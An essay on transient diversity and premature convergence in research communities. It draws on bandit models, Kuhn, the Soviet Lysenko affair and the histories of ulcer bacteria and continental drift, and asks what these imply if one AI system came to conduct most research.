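# Transient diversity in research communities and the risk of concentrating inquiry in one AI system

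## How a research community chooses between rival hypotheses

Researchers who work on the same question often disagree about the answer. For a time this is useful, because some pursue one hypothesis and some pursue its rival, so both get tested. Philosophers call this spread of effort *transient diversity* when it lasts long enough to test the rival hypotheses and then ends with most of the field agreeing on one. If agreement comes too early, a field can settle on the worse hypothesis and stop gathering the evidence that would reveal the mistake, a failure known as *premature convergence*.

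Philosophers, economists and psychologists use mathematical models, computer simulations, laboratory experiments and historical cases to study how research communities choose between rival hypotheses. Much of this work belongs to network epistemology. Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes this field as the study of how the structure of a social network influences the beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon.

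Human research communities have sometimes kept pursuing a neglected hypothesis because a few people were stubborn, had not heard the latest results, or worked where nobody could stop them. If one AI system came to choose, carry out and judge most research, whether as one process or as many copies, it might have no equivalent of these people. It might then stop testing the rivals of its leading hypothesis too soon.

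### Two treatments and ten doctors

Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients, and every doctor knows this. A new treatment cures either 60% or 40%, and nobody knows which. Doctors can learn about the new treatment only by giving it to patients.

Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or "arms", with unknown rates of success and wants to play the best one as often as possible. The gambler *exploits* by playing the arm that currently looks best and *explores* by playing another arm to learn about it, which usually means giving something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) applies the distinction to a scientist who wants a better treatment for a disease. She can build on the dominant hypothesis about its cause or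 try a new idea that may lead nowhere.

A doctor's *credence* is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is the better one. Suppose she starts at 0.6, which is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. She updates using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a credence on new evidence. A cure is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is good (60%) as if it is bad (40%), so each cure multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. If she treats ten patients and four recover, she has seen two more failures than cures, so her odds fall to about 0.67 and her credence to 0.4.

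A treatment that cures six patients in ten on average will cure four or fewer in a group of ten about one time in six, so a researcher can get a poor result without having made an error.

Which treatment she uses next depends on how far ahead she looks. At a credence of 0.4, she expects the new treatment to cure 48% of patients (0.4 × 60% plus 0.6 × 40%), slightly fewer than the old one would. A *myopic* agent always takes the option that currently looks best, ignoring what it could learn from trying another. A myopic doctor so placed goes back to the old treatment, and because using it gives her no evidence about the new one, she never tries the new one again.

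A more patient doctor would also count the benefit to later patients, which the myopic doctor ignores. Suppose 1,000 patients are still to come. Giving ten of them the new treatment cures 0.2 fewer patients on average. But if six or more of the ten recover, her credence rises back to at least 0.6 and she gives the new treatment to the remaining 990. Even allowing for the chance that a lucky run misleads her, the small trial produces about fifteen extra cures on average.

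A doctor has some reason to choose the treatment that currently looks best, since she owes something to the patient in front of her. There is also a social reason to expect too little exploration. Zollman points out that exploration is a public good, because the person who tries the doubtful option bears the risk while everyone who hears the result benefits. Each doctor would do well to let a colleague run the trial, so perhaps nobody will run it.

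The communication network determines who hears the result. Modellers often compare three patterns. In a *cycle*, the agents form a ring and each hears its two neighbours. In a *wheel*, each agent in the ring also hears a shared hub. In a *complete* network, everyone hears everyone.

Suppose there are ten myopic doctors and the new treatment is in fact better. Seven start with a credence of 0.4 that it is better, so they use the old treatment. The other three start above 0.5, so they each try the new treatment on ten patients. In the cycle, at least two sceptics sit between any two of these three, so none of the three hears another's results.

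| Doctor | Credence at the start | Cures out of ten | Credence afterwards, complete network | Credence afterwards, cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.60 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.65 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

In the complete network, all ten doctors see the pooled result of 14 cures among 30 patients. Every doctor's credence in the new treatment is then below one half, so they all use the old one and produce no further evidence about the new one. A good treatment does this badly in 30 patients about one time in ten. In the cycle, with the same patients, outcomes and reasoning, doctors A and B give up the new treatment, but doctor C has seen only her own seven cures and carries on. Her two neighbours hear of her success, their credences rise from 0.4 to 0.77, and they start using the new treatment too.

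The example shows only that this can happen. With different luck, the complete network would have spread a correct belief to all ten doctors in a single step, while the cycle was still passing it from neighbour to neighbour. Simulations can estimate how often each outcome occurs. In some models, communities whose members see fewer of each other's results reach the truth more often but more slowly, a finding philosophers call the Zollman effect.

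The value of spreading effort across rival hypotheses depends a good deal on two conditions. The first is that researchers get evidence only about the options they choose. A doctor who rejects a treatment sees no more of its results, whereas an astronomer who rejects a theory of comets still sees the comet. The second is that the problem is hard. If a new treatment cured 95% of patients, a handful of trials would settle the matter and nobody would need to protect the minority view. Zollman finds that a spread of effort helps mainly when the options differ little or their results vary a lot. He also finds that most ways of preserving the spread delay agreement, and that some tend to split a community into lasting camps.

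### Kuhn's problem of rational disagreement

The ten doctors disagreed at the outset because the example was set up that way. In a real science, the source of such differences is less obvious. If every researcher applied the same correct method to the same published evidence, they would all rank the hypotheses in the same order and all have reason to work on the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community whose members care only about finding the truth might pursue only the line of inquiry that looked most promising at the start. He then asked whether a desire for fame and fortune might help science by drawing some researchers to other lines of inquiry.

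The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in the postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that there is "no neutral algorithm for theory-choice", no procedure that would bring every member of a group to the same decision if each applied it properly. He thought this was fortunate. He wrote elsewhere that if scientists shared such an algorithm, all who conformed to it "would make the same decision at the same time", and nobody would develop a new theory while it was still weak.

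In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Kuhn describes five criteria that scientists share for judging theories. A good theory should be accurate, consistent with itself and with accepted theories in neighbouring fields, broad in scope, simple, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to new findings. But each criterion is imprecise, and they often conflict with one another.

Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and that of Copernicus, with the Sun there. The Copernican system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler drastically revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the day, which used a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and how pumps work. The Copernican system was simpler, but only in one sense. Calculating a planet's position took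 about as much work in either system, but to explain the broad pattern of its motion Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy two. Kepler and Galileo cared about that kind of simplicity. Kuhn suggests that if nobody had cared about it, the improvements in accuracy would never have come and the work of Copernicus might have been forgotten.

Two scientists with the same evidence can reasonably weigh the same considerations differently. Critics complained that this reduced the choice of theories to mob psychology. Kuhn replied that the reasons are good ones and eventually decide the matter for the group, but that they work as values, which people can share and still apply differently. The community of specialists, rather than any one member, then makes the effective decision. This reply answers the charge of irrationality fairly well, but it leaves open whether such differences produce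 the right amount of disagreement, or enough of it where a field needs it. The formal models address roughly that question.

Two of Kuhn's critics defended habits that look like faults in an individual scientist, both in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), a volume of debate about Kuhn's work. Karl Popper is best known for the view that scientists make progress by trying to refute their own theories, but he also held that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play". He reasoned that a researcher who gives in to criticism too easily never finds out how strong the theory was.

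Paul Feyerabend went further and proposed two principles. *Tenacity* means keeping a theory despite results that contradict it. He argued that theories can improve and experiments can mislead. For example, physicists needed about twenty-five years to account for the anomalies in D. C. Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt to detect the Earth's motion through space. A new theory may also clash with the evidence only because a neighbouring science is less developed. Nobody could expect the invention of the telescope to immediately produce a correct account of how the eye sees through one. *Proliferation* means introducing rival theories even when the accepted one looks flawless, because a rival magnifies difficulties that supporters of the accepted theory had learned to tolerate. Feyerabend's evidence was nineteenth-century physics, in which mechanics, the theory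 of heat and electrodynamics contradicted one another, and special relativity grew out of the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's electrodynamics.

Feyerabend saw no reason why the proliferation of theories should ever stop. Advocates of transient diversity think it should, because patients on the worse treatment are worse off, and once doctors have tested both treatments properly, keeping patients on the worse one no longer helps doctors learn which is better.

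### Four things a community can concentrate

People who worry that a field has become too uniform may mean different things. A community can concentrate its information, its priors and methods, its effort, or its judgment, and it can concentrate one of these without concentrating the others.

Information is concentrated when everyone sees every result, as in the complete network. It also matters whether people see results or only conclusions. In Zollman's example, people in a line each draw three marbles from a bag in private, then announce in turn whether they think the bag holds more red or more blue. The first person says red. The second has drawn two blue and one red, but knows the first must have drawn at least two reds. Their six marbles are therefore either evenly split or four red and two blue, so the second person also says red. From then on, the announcements carry very little information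 about anyone's marbles, and the whole line can be wrong even when all the marbles drawn, taken together, point to the right answer.

Priors are the credences people hold before the evidence comes in, and methods are the ways they gather and weigh it. If all ten doctors had started with a credence of 0.4, none would have tried the new treatment. This would have happened without any bad luck, and changing the network would not have prevented it. A shared method is also dangerous, because people who rely on the same faulty test will repeat its errors and take the repetition for confirmation. The modelling literature treats information flow and diversity of method separately. *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity* cites, as distinct findings, that restricting the flow of information can improve inquiry and that a variety of learning strategies tends to benefit science.

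Allocation concerns who decides what each researcher works on. In the example, each doctor decides for herself. A national health service could instead decide for all of them. After 14 cures in 30, it might end the trial everywhere, or it might pay three clinics to continue for another year even though no doctor in the country would choose to, which would keep the better treatment from being abandoned. In models of the division of labour such as Kitcher's, scientists choose for themselves in response to rewards such as credit. Their choices are compared with those of an imagined central planner, who would assign researchers to approaches so as to maximise the community's chance of success.

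Judgment means deciding what counts as established. In Kuhn's account, it emerges from the decisions of many specialists, and nobody can overrule them. An academy, a ministry or a licensing agency can instead declare a question closed. Doctor C may still have her seven cures and her high credence after that, but her work cannot change anyone's mind if her colleagues no longer accept her results as evidence.

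Every model or historical case of transient diversity concerns one or more of these four. A modeller can vary one and hold the rest fixed, but in historical cases one seldom changes alone, because an authority strong enough to declare a question closed can usually also decide who gets a laboratory.

The copies of a single AI research system might read one another's results within seconds, start from the same training, take their assignments from one scheduler and defer to one verdict. This concentration is not inevitable, because the system's operators could withhold results from some copies, give others different starting credences, or reserve computing time for a hypothesis that every copy rates second. Each of these measures would reduce only one of the four kinds of concentration.

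## Soviet biology under one authority, 1928–1965

Soviet biology is the best-known example of a science in which a state concentrated both judgment and allocation. In the 1920s Soviet geneticists were among the leaders of their field. By the autumn of 1948 they could no longer teach genetics or openly do research on it. The state had adopted the theory of heredity of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1965.

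### From a seed treatment to a theory of heredity

Nikolai Vavilov, the leading Soviet plant geneticist, collected seeds in about fifty countries and set up a network of breeding stations and a state system for testing new varieties. In 1929 he became president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko, the son of a Ukrainian peasant, worked at a breeding station in Azerbaijan that belonged to Vavilov's plant institute, where he studied how cold affects crop growth.

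Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn, and a hard frost can kill it. Lysenko proposed chilling the seed first and sowing it in spring, a technique he called *vernalization*. He claimed that it would greatly increase yields and changed the plant's heredity. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, note that chilling did shorten the growing period, which might have helped in cold regions, but that earlier researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had seen no rise in yields. In November 1929 four Soviet specialists called the technique promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it, but in 1931 the government ordered farms to use it.

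Historians differ over how much credit Lysenko's early work deserves. Nils Roll-Hansen, whose book is the subject of Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, takes its promise seriously, while Borinskaya and colleagues describe many of his reported successes as imaginary. The specialists of 1929 could easily have accepted both views, since an idea can be promising and still need testing.

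Officials were in a hurry because Stalin's forced collectivization had led to a crisis in agriculture. According to *Stalin och Lysenko* (Medvedev, 2003), a party and government resolution of 1931 cut the time allowed for breeding a new variety from ten or twelve years to four or five. Vavilov and most geneticists thought the targets unrealistic, but Lysenko promised to meet them, so an official judging by promises alone would have chosen him.

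By 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious for farms and sometimes harmful, because fewer treated seeds sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies for these problems. That year Vavilov lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. Between 1936 and 1938 the state executed 12 of the academy's 52 academicians, and in 1938 Lysenko became its president.

The police arrested Vavilov in August 1940, and he starved to death in prison in January 1943. Borinskaya and colleagues trace the arrest to a 1939 letter in which Lysenko and his ideologist, Isai Prezent, denounced Vavilov to the prime minister. Medvedev adds that neither Lysenko nor Stalin signed any of the arrest papers, and he thinks the police arranged this to hide the two men's involvement. After the arrest, Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. At Vavilov's plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were executed or died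 in prison, twelve spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs.

Even so, schools and universities went on teaching genetics, and biologists went on criticising Lysenko in print until 1948.

### The session of August 1948

After the war the geneticists regained some ground. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and Nikolai's brother, became president of the Academy of Sciences, the country's main scientific body. The Academy planned a second genetics institute outside Lysenko's control. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the party's science section, told a meeting of party lecturers that Lysenko had done damage by suppressing other approaches. Zhdanov wanted to end monopolies in every field of research and encourage a variety of methods (Kojevnikov, 1998, *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*).

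Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered to resign. Stalin took his side, and a minister recorded that Stalin told the Politburo there was no room in the party for personal opinions. Stalin then had Lysenko write a report on the state of biology and edited all 49 pages himself. Where Lysenko had written that all science is based on class, Stalin wrote "Ha, ha, ha" in the margin and asked about mathematics and Darwin. He also added a passage supporting the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the old idea that changes an organism undergoes in its lifetime can pass to its offspring.

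Lysenko delivered the report to the agricultural academy at a session that ran from 31 July to 7 August. About 700 people attended. The organisers had prepared it quickly and quietly, so most of his opponents from outside the academy did not know of it, and only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. Towards the end, Lysenko told the audience that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it" (*Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, 1948). Medvedev says that this claim was untrue and that Stalin had instructed Lysenko to make it. Three of the eight defenders recanted immediately and four later. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

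Kojevnikov compares the session to a party congress. Communists could argue before a congress voted, but afterwards the losing side had to stop. Lysenko's supporters said that the geneticists had already lost a debate in 1939 and had become a disloyal faction by carrying on. Under such a rule, a field can have rival hypotheses for a while, but politicians decide when to end the competition, whether or not scientists have finished testing them.

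Historians disagree about whether Lysenko was bound to win. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was, because the Cold War made geneticists with foreign friends look suspect and Stalin needed someone to blame for another famine. Medvedev puts most weight on Stalin's own belief in the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Kojevnikov rejects the view that the party set out to control science completely, which he calls the standard interpretation and finds in the work of the historian Nikolai Krementsov. In his account, politicians set the rules of debate, scholars brought their own disputes, and the result depended on how well each side used the rules. This explains the variety of outcomes across the sciences better than a master plan does. In biology, though, Stalin had made up his mind at least nine months before the session, when he wrote to Lysenko that the only scientific position was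 that of Ivan Michurin, the dead plant breeder whose name Lysenko had attached to his own doctrine.

On 23 August the minister of higher education ordered the dismissal of everyone who had actively opposed that doctrine. Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed that autumn, 66 of them professors. He estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leading positions. Kojevnikov, working from party and ministry files, gives a higher count for professors, with over a hundred replaced, along with a dozen directors. The Academy of Sciences lost fewer people than the universities because Sergei Vavilov publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas, and in return the party let the Academy conduct its own purge.

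### Why failures did not count against the doctrine

After the session, Lysenko ran the agricultural academy, the Institute of Genetics and the genetics department of the main agricultural college. Prezent ran the biology faculty at Moscow State University and a department in Leningrad. Universities rewrote their courses, and officials destroyed several textbooks and the mutant strains geneticists needed for experiments. *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, shows the Academy's leaders requiring all its naturalists to reorganise their work and develop the teachings that Lysenko had continued. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, a botanical journal published a criticism of Lysenko's views on species.

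The same authority decided how to interpret field trials. In December 1946 Stalin gave Lysenko some seed of branching wheat, a variety with unusually large ears, and Lysenko praised it in the newspapers before he had harvested any. The next October he reported discouraging results to Stalin. The crop at Odessa had yielded 500 kilograms per hectare, about half the regional average. Frost had destroyed the crop at Omsk, and yields near Moscow had ranged from 400 to 3,000 kilograms per hectare.

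Stalin replied that Odessa was too dry and Moscow had too little sun, suggested trying the wheat near Kiev, and promised government support. This was a reasonable response to one bad season, but after the next one nobody had the standing to say that the wheat was at fault. Lysenko promised 10,000 kilograms per hectare for 1948, when ordinary Soviet wheat yielded 700 or 800, and on the second day of the August session the delegates toured his experimental station to see the wheat growing. The larger sowing of 1948 failed too, according to Medvedev, and this time the newspapers did not mention it.

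Meanwhile, Lysenko's doctrine got credit for successes achieved by other methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease, but he told the August session that he had worked on Lysenko's principles. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that leading breeders kept using Vavilov's methods while pretending to use Lysenko's.

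In the example of the ten doctors, no new evidence about the better treatment appeared because nobody used it. Soviet breeders, however, kept using genetics, and evidence against Lysenko kept arriving. Farm workers knew that his techniques failed, and by the early 1950s reports of the failures had reached Stalin. The lack of anyone who could act on this information was thus a bigger problem than a shortage of it. Lysenkoism is therefore poor evidence about whether scientists should share fewer results, but much better evidence about what happens when one authority decides which results count.

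### The return of genetics

Lysenko's position weakened slightly in Stalin's last years, when Prezent lost his posts. After Stalin died in 1953, biologists who had lost their jobs began returning to Leningrad State University, where lectures on genetics resumed in 1955. That year three biologists wrote a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's domination of biology and gathered more than 300 signatures for it. The signatories included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg, as well as leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily ignore.

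Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but stayed on as an adviser to Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1956 and 1957 geneticists set up laboratories inside the Academy's physics institutes, and the Academy opened an Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Lysenko returned briefly to the presidency in 1961. He lost his protection when the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and lost the Institute of Genetics in 1965. His followers kept many posts in agricultural colleges, and the official who had chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy until 1978.

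Geneticists rebuilt their science from places Lysenko did not control, namely physics institutes and foreign countries where research had continued throughout. Borinskaya and colleagues say that James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the double helix in Cambridge in 1953 showed even non-biologists in the Soviet Union that Lysenko's ideas were absurd. If Lysenko had controlled biology everywhere, there would have been no foreign results to compare with his. A single AI system that did most of the world's research might also leave no independent research to compare with its own.

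### Physics and linguistics under the same state

The Soviet state ruined genetics but also funded excellent physics and mathematics, so central funding alone cannot explain the damage to genetics. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian describes a strong physics community that formed in the 1920s and 1930s. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who led the atomic bomb project, to spare no expense. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, including miners and builders.

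Holloway says that the planners of the Soviet atomic bomb pursued every path, as the Americans had, and so developed both plutonium and enriched uranium. This shows that a central authority can fund rival approaches when it badly wants a result and cannot dispute the outcome of a test. However, Soviet spies had already reported much of what worked in America, which weakens the example.

Physics nearly had its own August session. In the winter of 1948–49, a committee spent three months rehearsing a 600-person conference at which physicists were to attack "idealism", the charge Lysenko had used against genetics. The conference never took place. As physicists tell it, Kurchatov warned that it would delay the bomb. A review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* repeats the story that Stalin told his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, to leave the physicists in peace because they could always be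 shot later.

Kojevnikov (1996) found no document to support this. The archives show that the party's secretariat approved a short note that called the meeting badly prepared and proposed no new date. He suspects a quiet intrigue in which Sergei Vavilov may have taken part. He also thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory. Physicists who accepted relativity and quantum mechanics had held power in the field since the late 1920s. Soviet physics was therefore also fairly concentrated, but competent people ran it.

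Stalin ended a bad monopoly in linguistics in 1950, two years after imposing one in biology, and neither result depended on what most specialists thought. The followers of Nikolai Marr, who had announced a revolutionary theory of language in the 1920s, spent 1949 silencing their opponents institute by institute. Party leaders in Georgia protected Arnold Chikobava, one of the few linguists who still resisted openly, and in April 1950 they introduced him to Stalin. Stalin had him write an article for the newspaper *Pravda*, then joined the debate with his own article against Marr. Within months the conventional, internationally accepted approach was dominant again.

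Ideology, terror and falsified data are rival explanations of what happened to genetics, and each is partly right. Lysenko took his vocabulary from ideology, but ideology could be made to fit almost anything. Sergei Vavilov argued that quantum physics confirmed Lenin's philosophy, and Stalin struck the class rhetoric out of Lysenko's report. Terror killed the leading geneticists and frightened the rest, yet teaching and criticism survived the purges of the 1930s and stopped only after the official verdict of 1948. Medvedev says that Lysenko often faked his results, but fraud usually ends sooner than his did when other researchers can repeat a trial and publish what they find.

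### Polanyi and Bernal on planning science

Scientists in Britain were already arguing about Soviet planning before the war. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist, visited Moscow in 1935 and met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Communist Party theorist. Bukharin told him that under socialism scientists would spontaneously work on the problems of the current Five-Year Plan. Polanyi spent much of the rest of his life defending the independence of science, according to *Exploration and Exploitation in Scientific Inquiry* (Kaaronen, 2018).

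J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and Marxist, made the best-known case for planning science in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). Bernal thought that uncoordinated scientists wasted effort repeating one another's work, lost useful results in a disorderly mass of journals, and neglected urgent human needs. He wanted a plan flexible enough to accommodate unexpected discoveries, and he admired the Soviet Union for taking science seriously. His defense of Lysenko after 1948 hurt his argument.

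Polanyi answered the planners by comparing science to a team trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. The best method, he wrote, is for all the helpers to work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, so that each can respond to every piece the others place. If a director gave all the orders, the helpers would stand idle waiting for instructions, and the team would work little faster than the director alone. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate themselves much as these helpers would without a director. Each can judge only the fields near their own, but these areas overlap and together cover all of science, so no one person needs to oversee it.

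Polanyi took Lysenko's career to show what happens when a state directs research. That is a fair criticism of letting a state judge scientific claims, but the case is weaker evidence against letting it allocate research resources. A planner could have followed the 1929 advice and tested vernalization on a few farms while paying geneticists to continue their work, much as the central planner in the formal models would.

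Polanyi's puzzle also leaves out misleading evidence. A helper can see at once whether a piece fits, but a medical or agricultural trial can by chance make a good option look bad. The ten doctors in the complete network worked as Polanyi recommended and still gave up the better treatment. Self-coordination would have protected Soviet geneticists from Lysenko, but a run of unlucky results could still have misled them.

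## Minority hypotheses that overturned a consensus, 1912–2005

For decades, nearly all twentieth-century doctors worked on the wrong hypothesis about what causes stomach ulcers, and most geologists rejected continental drift for about forty years. No government imposed either view. In both fields a minority turned out to be right, and philosophers still argue over what to conclude from the two cases about protecting dissent.

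### Ulcers, acid and bacteria

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. By the late nineteenth century, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. Researchers repeatedly saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of animals and sometimes of people. In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, found them in 13 of 35 stomachs that surgeons had partly removed, but thought they were harmless and had settled near existing ulcers.

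In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, looked for the bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 people and found none. He concluded that earlier researchers had seen bacteria from the mouth, which multiplied in the stomach only after death or close to an ulcer. Palmer had used haematoxylin and eosin, the standard tissue stain, which barely shows these bacteria. A silver stain shows them clearly. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) point out in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* that Freedberg and Barron had already stressed this in a paper Palmer cited. Meanwhile, gastroenterologists and surgeons argued about which drugs and operations best reduced acid, according to the Medical Journal of Australia's *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*.

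John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, the Greek authorities rejected the treatment, and he was eventually fined for using it. His evidence was that his patients got better, but ulcers often heal temporarily with any treatment or none. He died in 1980, a year after a pathologist in Australia noticed the bacteria again.

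In June 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital, saw a thin blue line on the surface of a stomach sample and thought it was made of bacteria. His colleagues could not see them until he applied a silver stain. In his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), Warren explains that well-preserved samples had been rare until doctors began using the flexible endoscope, a tube passed down the throat, and that he happened to be interested in bacterial stains. Clinicians told him that everybody knew the stomach was sterile, and asked why nobody had described the bacteria before. People had described them many times, but few doctors knew of it.

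Barry Marshall, a trainee who needed a research project and disliked the one he was offered, joined Warren in 1981. The next year they took samples from 100 consecutive patients. Technicians threw the cultures away after two days, as they did with routine samples, until some plates stayed in the incubator for five days over Easter and the bacteria grew. *Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to the *Lancet*, announced the organism. Their full paper, *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984), reported it in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers. The editors had wanted to publish the paper but could not find reviewers who believed the findings. Martin Skirrow, a microbiologist who had heard Marshall speak at a conference, had the work repeated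 in his laboratory and told the journal the results were similar.

The doubters had some good reasons, since most infected people have no symptoms and the bacteria might have moved into tissue that something else had inflamed. In 1984 Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria, an episode Gleed recounts in *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize*. He developed severe gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer. Better evidence came in 1988, when Marshall, Warren and colleagues published a double-blind trial. Healed duodenal ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who had lost them. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health accepted the bacterial explanation in February 1994, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

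### Whether Palmer's study ended the search

Zollman made this history a leading example in network epistemology. In his view, every doctor who dropped the bacterial hypothesis after 1954 had a good reason, since Palmer's study was large and looked careful. The field suffered, he thought, because so many people read and believed the study at once, and he wrote that it "was too influential". Medical authors often tell the story the same way. *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, a recent review, attributes a decline in enthusiasm for research on the bacteria to the 1954 survey.

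Radomski and colleagues tested whether doctors were still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published, as this reading assumes. They collected English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer and searched the text for words such as "bacteria" and "spirochete". Only four of 162 papers named bacteria as a possible cause, and one of those discussed the idea in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145. Rudolf Schindler, a pioneer of gastroscopy, also wrote in 1947 that nobody had convincingly proved a bacterial cause of chronic gastritis "in a single case", according to the review *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer*.

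A broader search by Radomski and colleagues is, if anything, harder to reconcile with the usual story. In PubMed, the main index of medical research, they found ten articles from 1943–53 that mentioned both peptic ulcer and bacteria, and thirteen from 1954–64. Most of the first ten were about other matters, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. Still, the number should have fallen if Palmer had stopped an active line of research. The evidence is limited because the search covered only papers in English and the index is patchy for those years.

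Radomski and colleagues list several reasons doctors lost interest in bacteria as a cause of ulcers. Surgeons had found that cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, relieved ulcers. Ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, which drew attention to stress. The best-known bacterial theory had also failed. From 1915, Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci reached the stomach through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and he advised surgeons to remove the source, but other researchers could not reproduce his results.

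Zollman's account could still apply in a different form. Doctors who learned that Rosenow was wrong about streptococci may have concluded that bacteria in general were not worth pursuing, which would also be premature convergence. But nobody has shown that news of his error spread too widely, or that doctors who had missed it would have kept looking for a bacterial cause.

Radomski and colleagues also argue that a flawed result which reaches everyone also reaches people able to spot the flaw. That is often true, but Palmer's 1954 conclusion went largely unchallenged until 1983, when Marshall pointed out a problem with the stain that readers could have raised from the start. The most likely reason, as Radomski and colleagues' own figures suggest, is that hardly anyone was working on the bacteria, so hardly anyone had reason to check. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of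 the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the hypothesis still deserved research in the 1950s because its supporters had a reasonable reply to each of the main objections.

Between Palmer and Warren, no group of researchers kept testing the bacterial hypothesis the way advocates of transient diversity would want. Lykoudis was isolated and stubborn, which let him go on treating patients, but he persuaded almost nobody. Warren came from another discipline, studying tissue rather than acid, and he needed no grant to look more closely at samples his laboratory already received. Marshall later found separate funding through a partnership with a drug company, which began in 1985 according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist*.

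More isolation would probably have slowed acceptance, since replication in another country and a controlled trial helped most. A small budget for an unfashionable question might have sped it up. Antibiotics were available in 1954, and so were silver stains, with which somebody could have repeated Palmer's survey. Even so, the field could not have avoided the whole delay, because good samples were rare before the 1970s and the bacteria are hard to grow. In 1975 two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, saw bacteria in 80% of their gastric ulcer patients but identified them as *Pseudomonas*, a possible contaminant.

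### Continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and since moved apart. He expanded the argument into a book in 1915. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and so do many of the rock formations on either side. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across an ocean, occur only in southern Africa and South America. Ancient glaciers also left marks in India and other places that are now warm.

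Most geologists explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents consist of lighter rock than the ocean floor and so cannot sink into it. His explanation of what moved the continents was weaker. He suggested forces from the Earth's rotation and tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too small. At a symposium in New York in 1926, most of the American speakers rejected drift. One of them, Rollin Chamberlin, quoted a colleague's complaint that geologists would have to forget seventy years of learning and start again if they were to believe Wegener.

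In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes doubts that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, since they had accepted other phenomena, such as the ice ages, before anyone could explain them. She argues that drift clashed with American geologists' beliefs about how to do science. They distrusted Alfred Wegener because he seemed to start from a theory and then collect evidence for it.

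Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, and the hypothesis of continental drift survived best where the local rocks supported it. Alexander du Toit, who had mapped much of South Africa, travelled to South America in 1923 to compare the two continents, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington. He found many matches and defended drift for the rest of his life. In Britain, Arthur Holmes, an authority on dating rocks by their radioactivity, suggested that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could move continents. He included the idea in the last chapter of a popular textbook in 1944. In Tasmania, Warren Carey taught drift to his students and held a symposium on it in 1956.

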